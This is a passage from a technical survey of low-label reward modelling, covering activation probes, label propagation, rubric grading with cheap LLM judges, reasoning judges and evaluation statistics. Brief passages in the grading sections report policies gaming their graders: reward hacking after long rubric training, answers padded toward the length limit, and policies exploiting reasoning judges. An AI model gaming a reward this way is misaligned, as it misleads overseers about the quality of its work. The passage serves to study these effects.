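| Head on a frozen backbone | 4,096 | 13 GB | 8 KB | 18 minutes per pass |
| Probe on saved activations | 4,096 | under 1 GB | 8 KB, plus 164 MB of activations | 18 minutes once, then seconds per pass |

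These are rough estimates. The memory figures count 16 bytes for each trained weight, including its gradient and optimiser values, and 2 bytes for each frozen one. They leave out the intermediate results that full fine-tuning and LoRA also store. The times assume 500 tokens per text and an NVIDIA A100 running at 40% of its peak speed. Reading a token takes about two operations per weight, and computing gradients takes four more. LoRA skips about half of the gradient work because it needs no gradients for the frozen weights.

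Freezing the backbone cuts the compute for a single pass to about a third. Saving the activations helps most when a team trains many times, for instance in active learning or cross-validation. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, tried 540 training settings in about nine GPU-minutes on saved activations from a 2B backbone. They report using about a thousandth of the compute of full fine-tuning, not counting the compute to run the backbone. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) reports that reward models trained on saved embeddings need no large GPU and give more consistent results from run to run.

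None of this reduces the compute needed for scoring by much, because every new answer still has to go through the backbone. A probe on a middle layer can save up to half of that compute, because the layers above it don't have to run.

### Why fewer trained weights can mean fewer labels

As explained earlier, the error of a linear head grows with the square root of the ratio of weights to comparisons. LoRA trains about 4,000 times as many weights as the probe, but this overstates the difference in labels needed, because a short LoRA run moves those weights only slightly. Still, LoRA can change the features that pretraining produced, while a probe can only choose how to weigh them, so LoRA has many more ways to fit chance patterns in the data when labels are few.

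Making the reward head larger may not help. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) used a policy's activations to predict its reward. A linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the true values, while seven larger neural networks reached 0.75 to 0.81.

Labels for a probe can cost very little. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted a probe to 3,766 GPT-4o judgements that cost about $2.43, then used the probe as the reward for training a policy. The judgements covered 500 answers, each checked against several criteria.

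Freezing the backbone also limits what the reward model can learn, because training cannot change the backbone's features. When Li and colleagues trained a 2B image-and-text model on 15,000 curated preference pairs, full fine-tuning scored 68.6% on Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 57.7% for training only a head on the frozen backbone.

### Turning 500 labels into 50,000

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used a probe to label training data for a policy. They started with up to 500 labelled pairs of answers and ran each answer, with its prompt, through a language model. They saved the activations at the final token from three layers near the middle, then trained the probe, a linear classifier, to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. In each of 50,000 unlabelled pairs, they marked the answer with the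 higher predicted probability of being preferred as the winner. They then trained a policy on these labels with DPO or a similar method.

The probe judges single answers, but it was 5 to 15 points more accurate at comparing pairs of them. Training it on the difference between the two answers' activations, as in Bradley–Terry regression, might work even better, because the subtraction would cancel whatever the activations share from their common prompt.

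The researchers used Qwen3 0.6B to compare the probe with a LoRA classifier trained on the same 500 pairs and with the model itself, prompted as a judge. Nectar is another public preference dataset.

| Labelling method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, no labels | 49.6% | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| LoRA classifier | 56.5% | 57.2% | 85.5% |
| Linear probe | 57.7% | 62.1% | 75.3% |

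The probe beat the LoRA classifier on two datasets, although its lead on HH-RLHF is small enough to be chance. It lost by ten points on Nectar, so a probe isn't always the better use of 500 labels, and it's practical to try both. The prompted judge did no better than guessing at this size. Larger judges were much better on two of the datasets, and Qwen3 14B reached 71.2% on UltraFeedback and 89.9% on Nectar without any labels. A probe is most useful when a judge can't predict the preference from its instructions.

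The probe matches 58% to 62% of the labels in HH-RLHF, while a perfect scorer would match about 75%. People agree with each other on only about 63% of the pairs, which implies that about a quarter of the labels are wrong, as calculated earlier. Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that the probe is close to the limit because they compare its accuracy with the 63% agreement rate.

The main test compared policies trained with DPO on HH-RLHF. One policy learned from 50,000 probe labels, based on 500 original labels. The other learned from 500 to 5,000 original labels. An LLM judge compared their answers to 500 prompts. The table gives the share of prompts the probe-labelled policy won minus the share it lost, in percentage points.

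| Policy | 500 original labels | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | +18 | +6 | −21 | −21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | −6 | −26 | −39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +11 | +6 | −18 | −36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +3 | +6 | −13 | −32 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −3 | +2 | −32 | −47 |

With 500 labels each, the probe beat direct training for four of the five policies, but only the leads of 18 and 11 points are too large to be chance. In most cases, direct training overtook the probe between 1,000 and 2,500 labels. This suggests that using the probe with 500 labels is about as effective as training directly on 1,000 to 2,500. Using the probe to label more pairs would probably help little, because its mistakes all come from one set of weights and don't average out.

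The paper's larger claim, that the method can compete with 50 to 100 times as many labels, rests heavily on results from IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin. Policies trained with IPO on probe labels often beat those trained on 50,000 original labels. But on UltraFeedback and Nectar, the LLM judge rated the probe-label policies below policies trained with IPO on random labels at every model size. This suggests that IPO training was going wrong in some of these runs, so the results are weak evidence about the quality of the probe's labels.

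For Llama 3.2 3B, annotators in a small human evaluation also preferred policies trained using IPO with probe labels to those trained using IPO with 50,000 original labels, by 76% to 19%. With DPO, they preferred the policies trained on original labels by about three to one.

Label smoothing, which showed no clear benefit in the tests described earlier, helped with labels this noisy. With smoothing of 0.25, the 0.6B policy lost to the policy trained on 50,000 original labels 40% of the time, down from 63%, and won 25% of the time, up from 17%. Discarding the pairs on which the probe was least confident barely improved accuracy.

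Training the probe takes less than a minute. Labelling the 50,000 pairs added about 70% to the policy training time, but Galatolo and Beloucif describe a way to avoid most of this extra time. DPO already runs both answers through the policy, so the probe can use the activations from that pass.

### Alignment training and less common preferences

A language model's activations for preferred and rejected answers overlap heavily, but their averages differ, even in models that have had no preference training. Alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and common preferences, increased the distance between the averages by up to 40% on standard datasets.

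Galatolo and Beloucif found the opposite on PRISM, whose annotators come from many countries. When they grouped its conversations by the annotators' location and age, a pretrained model's averages for preferred and rejected answers differed clearly, but the difference was much smaller or absent in the aligned version of the same model. Their explanation is that training on one population's preferences weakens the signal for another's.

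The paper describes the signal as erased, which goes further than the evidence. Even if two averages move closer together, a probe can still separate the answers using other directions. A team with an unusual group of users should still try activations from the pretrained model as well as the chat model, since the comparison takes only one more pass over the data.

To test the whole method on such a group, the researchers trained a probe on 500 labels from people aged 18 to 24 in Africa and used it to label all of PRISM, about 27,000 pairs. They then compared a policy trained on the probe's labels with one trained on all the group's own labels. In six of eight comparisons, the policy trained on the probe's labels wrote answers closer to those the group had preferred. The researchers measured closeness by the similarity of text embeddings, which may reflect style more than quality, and nobody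 from the group judged the answers.

### Training on web text without preference labels

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, replaced human comparisons with ones based on the order of ordinary text. They cut mathematical web pages into 1,536-token passages and split each into a 512-token opening and a 1,024-token continuation. For each opening, the true continuation counts as the winner, and the continuations of the other passages in the batch count as losers.

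Let s(i, j) be the score of continuation j after opening i. The loss is

loss = average of −log σ(s(i, i) − s(i, j)) over all i and all j ≠ i, plus c × (average squared score of the true continuations + average squared score of the others).

The training loss combines the Bradley–Terry loss with a centering term (c = 0.01), which keeps scores near zero and so limits the margins. Limiting the margins matters here because many of the "losers" might be acceptable continuations. The average gain on RewardBench 2 was 7.7 points with the centering term and 6.4 without it. The term mattered more in best-of-N sampling on grade-school mathematics, where the reward model trained without it did best at small N but made worse choices than random selection at large N.

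The training text was only 11 million tokens, or about 7,200 passages. Training takes more compute than that suggests, because each batch of 32 passages requires scoring all 1,024 combinations of opening and continuation. If the 11 million counts each passage once, the reward model processes about 350 million tokens. With a 3B backbone, that would take about 15 hours on the A100 assumed above, which still costs little compared with human labels.

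The choice of losers made a large difference. When the researchers split passages only at sentence ends, the gain on RewardBench 2 fell from 7.7 points to 0.8. They think this happened because the sentence rule discarded many passages when the batches were built, so the remaining ones usually came from unrelated pages and were easy to tell apart. With free splitting, many losers came from nearby parts of the same page. These gains are the highest reached during training, measured on the benchmark itself, so they are somewhat optimistic.

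A gain of 7.7 points still leaves a weak reward model. A backbone with an untrained head scores about 26% on RewardBench 2, and the 3B Llama model finished at 36.2%. The best result was 57.0%, from Qwen2.5 7B. Skywork's 0.6B model, which was trained on labelled data, scores 61.3%, so downloading it gives better results at less than a tenth of the size.

Fan and colleagues also used the 7B reward model to train policies on competition mathematics and included a version with an untrained head as a control.

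| Reward model | 3B policy | 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8% | 42.3% |
| Untrained head | 39.9% | 42.8% |
| Trained on web text | 42.0% | 43.7% |
| Skywork 3B | 43.9% | 46.5% |

The untrained head accounts for most of the 3B policy's improvement, so that part can't be due to anything the reward model learned from the web text. Training on the text added 2.1 points for the 3B policy and 0.9 for the 8B policy.

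Training on web text may be more useful as preparation for labelled training. Fan and colleagues continued training on a mixture of four public preference datasets. RewardBench 2 scores rose by 6.5 points when this training started from the plain Llama 3.2 3B backbone and by 10.4 when it started from the version already trained on web text, with most of the extra gain on safety. But starting from the instruction-tuned version of Llama, which anyone can download, raised scores by 13.1 points. Web-text training therefore makes most sense when no good instruction-tuned backbone exists, for example in a language that few developers cover.

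### The image-and-text version

With losers drawn at random from other documents, the reward model mostly learns whether a text fits its prompt. Li and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible scorer, the best score is

score = log(P(text | prompt) / P(text)) + a constant for the prompt.

Suppose 80% of the texts on every topic are correct, whatever the prompt. The factor 0.8 then appears in both probabilities and cancels, as does the 0.2 for incorrect texts, so a correct and an incorrect text on the same topic get the same score.

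Li and colleagues avoid this by making each loser from its winner. They take a human-written image caption and change a detail, such as turning a red fence blue. Both captions have the same topic, so the reward model has to learn to tell them apart by accuracy. It can do so even if some of the original captions are wrong, as long as most are right. A program makes 22,000 such pairs in ten seconds on one processor core. In an earlier test where every loser was a caption from another image, the reward model correctly ordered 99% of pairs like those it was trained on but scored slightly below the untrained backbone on Multimodal RewardBench.

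The reward model is a linear head on a frozen Qwen3-VL backbone. In the 2B version, the head has 2,048 weights, and its input is the average activation of the answer's tokens four layers below the top. On the 4B backbone, using a middle layer instead of the last raised the score by 5.8 points. The researchers used a labelled benchmark to pick the layer, so the method still depends on some labels. On a second benchmark, VL-RewardBench, the 32B version scored 72.4%, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

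Benchmark scores did not predict how useful a reward model was in best-of-N sampling. On 500 hard questions about images, an 8B model wrote 16 answers to each. The 2B head picked a correct answer for 77.6% of the questions and the 8B head for 74.0%, although the 8B head had the higher score on VL-RewardBench. Picking the answer with the highest likelihood under the untrained 2B backbone reached 76.0%. On image captions, the outputs chosen by the heads trained on edits were no better than the policy's default output.

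The researchers then trained a head on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own answers, labelled by automatic checkers. This cut the share of captions mentioning an object absent from the image from about 37% to 32%, but the VL-RewardBench score fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. The same object checker labelled the captions and measured the final result, so the improvement may not extend to errors other than invented objects. The result is still a good reason for a small team to use some of its labels on its own policy's answers.

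### Letting a model label pairs consistently

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model search for a set of labels that fit together. Their method, internal coherence maximization, gives each possible set of labels the score

score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

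where α balances the two parts. A contradiction might be a label that A is better than B together with one that B is better than A. Without this penalty, giving every example the same label would score well.

The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step, the program picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally keeps one that lowers the score to avoid getting stuck.

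In a test of helpfulness and harmlessness that used the majority vote of four people as the answer key, a model trained on these labels did better than one trained on labels from single crowdworkers. Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model this way and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant's scores from Anthropic's production reward model matched those of an assistant trained with human labels. They were higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

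The method can only find preferences that the model already treats as natural. To show this, the researchers built pairs of poems in which the better one was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method's labels were no better than guesses, because nothing in the poems or the model could reveal that rule. A few labelled examples would have revealed it, so the probe's 500 labels are worth collecting when users have unusual tastes.

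### Confidence as a score

A model's own certainty provides a score without any training. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) groups such scores with those based on agreement among several answers. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes methods that reward a policy for being confident or for giving the same answer as most of its other attempts.

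*Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores a solution by averaging the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens of the final answer, leaving out the reasoning before it. If the answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the score is 0.8. Excluding the reasoning matters because most tokens in a solution give little evidence of whether it is right.

On RewardMATH, where the task is to find the one correct solution among ten, Qwen2.5 7B scored 27.1% with this confidence method and 13.3% when prompted as a judge. Perplexity, which uses the probability of the whole solution, scored 2.1%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. With a 32B model, the confidence method scored 40.2%, higher than every trained reward model in the comparison.

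The benefit for choosing answers was much smaller. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the 7B model got 71.2% right with one attempt and 72.2% when it picked its most confident answer out of 16. Taking the most common of the 16 answers gave 78.2%, and weighting those votes by confidence gave 79.2%. Confidence can therefore improve voting slightly, with little extra compute, on problems with short, definite answers. It doesn't apply to a letter or an explanation, because neither has a final answer whose tokens could be scored.

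Using confidence as a training reward is also risky, because a policy can raise it by becoming more certain of its existing answers, including the wrong ones.

### What else these signals measure

Scores built from a model's own knowledge can reflect who wrote a text rather than how good it is. Li and colleagues trained a scoring head to prefer human captions to a model's captions for the same images. On Multimodal RewardBench, where models wrote both answers, the head picked the better answer only 36% of the time. In best-of-N sampling, the captions it picked contained more invented objects than captions picked at random. The head had apparently learned to recognise human writing.

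Length also affects scores, and the direction of the effect can change with the backbone. The same training recipe produced a preference for shorter answers with the 2B backbone (a correlation of −0.57 between length and score) and for longer ones with the 8B backbone (+0.44). On a benchmark category that depends on length, the 2B head scored 99.8% and the 8B head scored 18.7%. Most of the training pairs had answers of equal length, so matching lengths within pairs isn't enough to remove the bias. Galatolo and Beloucif saw a related problem on Nectar, where their probe's errors tended to involve answers of different lengths.

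Backbones also differ in the values they favour. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships. Even when two reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, the Llama model scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma model scored "Love" highest.

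The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the original pretrained models. Christian and colleagues found it hard to remove when they trained their own reward models on identical data. The effect may be weaker on longer answers, since one-word answers are far from ordinary use. But those reward models had far more than 500 labels to overcome their backbones' biases, and a probe can't change the backbone at all. Fitting probes to two or three backbone families and reading the pairs on which they disagree takes little effort and can reveal such biases before training a policy.

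## Grading with a language model and written criteria instead

A reward model trained on comparisons learns from the labels what makes an answer good. A team can instead write its standards in a rubric and have an LLM judge check every answer against it. The team then spends its resources on grading every answer rather than on labels and training.

### How verdicts become a reward

Each criterion in a rubric has a weight, which is positive for something a good answer contains and negative for a fault. The judge reads the prompt, the answer and the criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. The reward is

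reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights).

Suppose someone who takes blood thinners asks what to do after hitting their head.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to get emergency care | +10 | Yes |
| Lists warning signs such as confusion | +5 | No |
| Recommends ibuprofen for the pain | −8 | Yes |

The reward is (10 − 8) / 15 = 0.13. Without the ibuprofen advice it would be 0.67, so a judge that overlooks one sentence can change the reward fivefold. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this reward has a fixed maximum of 1, and the verdicts on individual criteria show where an answer fell short.

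Writing the rubrics also takes work, because most methods use a different one for each prompt. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Many training sets use rubrics written by language models.

### What grading costs

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested how much a team loses by using an inexpensive grader. They trained Qwen3 policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, and also trained the 8B policy on legal and finance tasks from another benchmark, PRBench. They screened 52 models as graders and selected 12 to grade during training. Three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then scored the trained policies, serving as reference judges.

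Training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy wrote a group of eight answers. The algorithm subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. With 120 prompts per step, a run of 100 steps produced 96,000 answers to grade.

| Grader | Tokens per answer | Price per 1,000 answers | Bill for 96,000 answers |
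|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21,321 | $133.20 | $12,787 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17,093 | $99.70 | $9,571 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5,498 | $0.77 | $74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5,514 | $0.45 | $43 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 6,157 | $0.08 | $8 |

The bills are for answers that stay the same length during training, and longer answers would raise them. Running Gemma 4 26B on a team's own hardware would take about 14 hours on one H100 GPU.

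Opus cost 296 times as much as Gemma 4 26B, mostly because of its higher price per token. It also used about four times as many tokens, partly because the reference judges checked one criterion per call while the cheap graders checked up to three. In the screening test, where both models used the cheaper settings, Opus still cost about 80 times as much.

### What the cheap graders achieved

Plesner and colleagues compared the 8B policies trained with each grader against the best policy that any grader produced in the same setting. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B, their "balanced" choice, scored an average of one point out of 100 lower and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Policies trained with the cheapest grader that agreed with the reference judge on at least 80% of verdicts, typically GPT-oss 20B, scored 2.7 points lower. On the full medical test, they scored 6.2 points lower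 and achieved only 46% of the available improvement.

The table gives policy scores on HealthBench's hard tasks for some of the graders. Dashes mark missing results.

| Grader | Agreement with reference judges | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
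| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.32 | – | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | 76% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Two graders made the policies trained with them much worse. LFM2 24B agreed with the reference judges about as often as random guessing would, and the 1.7B policy trained with it ended up writing answers about one token long. All three policies trained with Qwen3 8B ended up worse than before training. Self-grading can't fully explain this, because only one of the three was Qwen3 8B itself. Plesner and colleagues did not find the cause, but Qwen3 8B gave no usable verdict on 8% of the criteria in the screening test, which may be a clue.

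Smaller policies also gained less from the cheapest grader, GPT-oss 20B, than the averages suggest. Training with it lowered the 4B policy's score from 0.38 to 0.36 and the 1.7B policy's from 0.29 to 0.26 on the full medical test, which includes easier tasks.

### Why agreement did not rank the graders

Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 235B agreed with the reference judges almost equally often, but training with one as the grader ruined the policies, while training with the other improved them. A partial explanation is that GRPO uses only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt.

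Suppose two answers deserve rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. If a grader wrongly rejects a criterion worth 0.2 in both, the rewards become 0.4 and 0.2. Despite these two mistakes, the update is the same because the difference between the rewards is still 0.2. A second grader makes only one mistake, so it has higher agreement with the correct grades, but it does more harm. It credits the worse answer with a criterion worth 0.3 that the answer does not meet, so the rewards become 0.6 and 0.7 and training favours the worse answer.

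Agreement also counts every verdict equally, whatever the criterion's weight. The researchers measured it on a fixed set of answers, not on the answers the policies wrote later. There were only 20 hard tasks, so differences of a few points on them could be due to chance.

Agreement is still useful for rejecting very weak graders. When Plesner and colleagues left out the Qwen3 8B grader, simple accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation in policy scores associated with the choice of grader. When they included it and looked only at the 8B policies, no measure of agreement accounted for more than about 10%. A team should therefore follow the agreement check with a short trial run and read some of the resulting answers.

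### Is a cheap grader good enough?

The paper's evidence doesn't fully support its title. The researchers never trained a policy with one of the reference judges, so they could not show that a $43 grader matches a $12,787 one. They chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results. The average gap covers 18 comparisons, but these come from only three trained policies per grader, without controlled repeats.

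They also did not specifically test whether the policies had learned to exploit the graders. On the legal and finance tasks, average answer length rose from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, close to the 5,000-token limit, whichever grader they used.

Other studies give mixed support. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports that a 32B judge was competitive with a 235B judge and a frontier commercial one. But in *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B policy once with each of five judges, using the same rubrics. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, so the best judge produced about twice the gain of the worst.

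Using two judges helped only when the training method took their disagreement into account. Averaging the two judges' ratings gave a score of 0.307, below the 0.338 from the better judge alone. The score rose to 0.347 when training ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most. The best combination also gave more weight to the more confident judge and reached 0.364. Two cheap judges may therefore be better value than one expensive judge, though no one has compared them at equal cost.

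Some weaknesses may appear only with longer training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7B policy on medical questions with each of two graders. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of frontier judges on 83% of verdicts, and GPT-oss 120B on 92%. With the weaker grader, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the stronger one it was still rising at the end of training. Plesner and colleagues stopped after about 100 steps on medical tasks and 50 on the others, perhaps too early to see such a decline.

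The title is broader than the evidence, which supports only the claim that in short runs, a well-chosen open model can do about as well as the more expensive graders tested, such as Grok 4.20.

### What a rubric leaves out

Even an accurate grader can reward bad answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 90% of the weight in their rubrics was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for penalising errors or unwanted content. After they trained a policy with the stronger grader, frontier judges preferred it to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when applying the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise.

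One remedy is to reward precision as well as coverage. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, split each answer into sentences and count the share that are both correct and needed to meet some criterion. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of this share and the usual rubric score. With equal weights, an answer that covers 80% of the rubric but has only 20% useful sentences scores 0.32. On one medical dataset, this reward raised the policy's win rate against its starting model from 10.6% to 68.0%. It also adds grading work, because the judge has to check every sentence.

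In about a third of the verdicts that Mahmoud and colleagues classed as wrongly favourable, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some of them. Splitting such criteria should help, but it gives the judge more to check. Grading may also need new criteria as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds them during training by comparing pairs of answers, and reports gains of up to eight points over fixed human-written rubrics.

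### Judges that reason before scoring

A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, and a reasoning reward model writes out an analysis first. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trains a reasoning reward model by reinforcement learning on about 420,000 pairs of answers. The model reads both answers, reasons at any length, and receives a reward of +1 for choosing the labelled winner and −1 otherwise. For comparison, the paper also trains models on the same data to give a verdict immediately.

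| Judge | RewardBench overall | Reasoning tasks | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, immediate answer | 80.2% | 79.5% | 69.7% |
| 7B, with reasoning | 82.2% | 90.0% | 70.4% |
| 32B, immediate answer | 90.4% | 90.9% | 85.1% |
| 32B, with reasoning | 91.2% | 98.3% | 81.1% |
| Skywork 27B, single score | 94.3% | 98.1% | 89.9% |

Reasoning helped mainly on mathematics, code and similar tasks, where working through a solution can reveal an error. It lowered the 32B judge's accuracy on difficult chat, and an ordinary reward model still had the best overall score. The reasoning judge's advantage was much larger when choosing the best of 32 answers to mathematics and knowledge questions, where the 32B version picked a correct answer 77.4% of the time, compared with 55.8% for Skywork.

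A reasoning judge may write about 900 tokens per verdict. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites one comparison in which generative judges took about five times as long as ordinary reward models. Judges that compare pairs need even more compute when there are many answers. A knockout tournament among 32 answers takes 31 comparisons, and comparing every pair takes 496.

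More reasoning also improves agreement with a stronger judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained 8B judges to imitate GPT-oss 120B. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, judges that wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning scored 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3.

These agreement scores again did not predict how policy training turned out. A 14B judge that answered immediately scored 87.8 and a 4B reasoning judge scored 85.9, but only the reasoning judge produced a policy that GPT-oss 120B rated highly. Giving the 14B judge rubrics raised its agreement to 89.7, but the policy trained with it still did not rate highly. The policies trained with reasoning judges also learned to exploit those judges, so their high ratings are weak evidence of better answers. The reasoning judges needed as many GPUs as the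 policy, 32 A100s for about 120 hours.

Using both types of model takes less compute than having a reasoning judge compare every answer. The survey suggests scoring every answer with an ordinary reward model and sending only the uncertain or top-ranked ones to a reasoning judge. With 32 answers, a knockout among the top four would take three comparisons, instead of 31 for a knockout among all of them. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines both types in a single model. If uncertainty determines which answers go to the judge, the ordinary model's scores need to be well calibrated.

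### Deriving a rubric from 70 comparisons

Teams that have a few comparisons but no rubric can have a language model work out the criteria. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, do this without training any weights:

1. For each labelled pair, a language model proposes criteria that explain why the winner is better.
2. A judge applies those criteria to the pair. If it picks the wrong answer, the model revises them, up to ten times.
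3. A program converts all the criteria to embeddings and selects a varied subset, adding whichever criterion most increases a determinant. The principle is the same as in D-optimal selection of comparisons.
4. When new pairs stop adding information, the model organises the criteria under five headings.

With HelpSteer3 data, the process stopped after 70 pairs, when the list had about 60 criteria. Unlike the HealthBench rubrics, this list applies to every prompt.

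| Scorer | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B as judge, no rubric | 74.4% |
| The same judge, shown five labelled pairs | 72.6% |
| The same judge, with a published hand-written prompt | 78.9% |
| The same judge, with the derived rubric | 80.9% |
| Skywork reward model, Qwen3 8B | 78.2% |
| Skywork reward model, Llama 3.1 8B, larger dataset | 86.5% |

Xie and colleagues emphasise that their method, using 70 pairs, beat a reward model trained on 26 million. But the judge model had already learned a great deal about good answers, and a hand-written prompt that needed no pairs achieved most of the gain. The method also relies on repeated votes, so scoring takes more compute, and a better-trained Skywork model still performs much better.

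The derived rubric seemed to reduce the preference for long answers. A 7B policy trained with DPO on the judge's labels had a win rate of 54.2% on Arena-Hard, about the same as the 55.1% for a policy trained on Skywork's labels. After a correction for style and length, its win rate was 57.0%, compared with 50.3% for the Skywork policy.

The full method, which checks each proposed criterion against the label, scored 2.4 points higher on RewardBench 2 than a version that wrote criteria once without checking them. *C2* (2026) found that a reasoning judge can become less accurate when it uses rubrics it wrote itself. Training on both helpful and misleading rubrics, made from 5,000 labelled pairs, improved its judgements.

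### When a small trained scorer is the better purchase

A trained scorer has the advantage when a team must score a very large number of answers or needs scores quickly. On the A100 assumed earlier, a 1.7B reward model could score 96,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each in about 45 minutes, compared with 14 hours for Gemma 4 26B on a faster GPU.

Such a scorer takes longer to pay off if you have to buy human labels for it. At $1.30 each, 500 comparisons cost $650, which would cover grading about 1.4 million answers with Gemma 4 26B, or 15 runs of the size above, but fewer than 5,000 answers with Opus. Downloading a reward model or training one on a judge's verdicts avoids the $650.

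A small scorer can also use a rubric. The probe in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* has a 1.7B backbone and grades one criterion at a time. It raised a policy's rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8B judge that wrote its verdicts raised the score only to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long to grade. When the 1.7B backbone was asked for written verdicts, it scored 0.44 for agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.84 for the probe.

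A probe like this is probably the best value for a team that already has rubrics and expects to grade many answers of the same kind. An ordinary scorer trained on comparisons works better for qualities that people recognise but struggle to define, such as a pleasant tone. An LLM judge makes more sense for small jobs, or when requirements change often, because the team can edit a criterion without retraining anything.

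## Testing a reward model when test labels are scarce

A team needs labelled pairs from outside the training set to measure how well any scorer works. Many teams can afford only a few hundred. With so few pairs, chance and labelling errors can easily outweigh the differences between good scorers.

### How precise a small test is

If a reward model would order 70% of all possible test pairs correctly, its measured accuracy on a random sample of n pairs varies around 70% with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), and about 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard deviations. With 500 pairs, that is 4.0 percentage points either way, so a measured 70% is compatible with a true accuracy from 66% to 74%.

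| Test pairs | 95% interval around 70% |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±12.7 points |
| 100 | ±9.0 points |
| 200 | ±6.4 points |
| 500 | ±4.0 points |
| 2,000 | ±2.0 points |

The formula assumes independent pairs. Pairs built from the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent pairs. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* accounts for this by resampling whole questions. On its 100 evaluation prompts, the policy trained with the 1.7B probe scored 0.643 (interval 0.573 to 0.708) and the policy trained with the 8B written judge scored 0.594 (interval 0.523 to 0.662), so the probe's lead could be due to chance.

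Picking the best of many models on one small test also tends to overestimate the chosen model's accuracy. If 20 models all have a true accuracy of 70% and make independent mistakes, the top score on 500 pairs will average about 74%. Real models share many mistakes, which reduces the effect, but it is still safer to choose a model on one set of pairs and measure its accuracy on another.

### Comparing two models on the same pairs

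If a team tests two such models on separate sets of 500 pairs, the difference between their scores has an interval of ±5.7 points. Testing both models on the same pairs usually gives a much more precise estimate of the difference, because the pairs that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which one model is right and the other is wrong.

Suppose two models are tested on the same 500 pairs. Model A alone is right on 15 of them and model B alone is right on 30, so B's accuracy is 3 percentage points higher. If the models were equally good, each of those 45 pairs would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so B is probably better. If the models had instead disagreed on 135 pairs, with A right on 60 and B right on 75, B would still lead by 3 points, but a split at least that uneven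 would occur by chance about 23% of the time.

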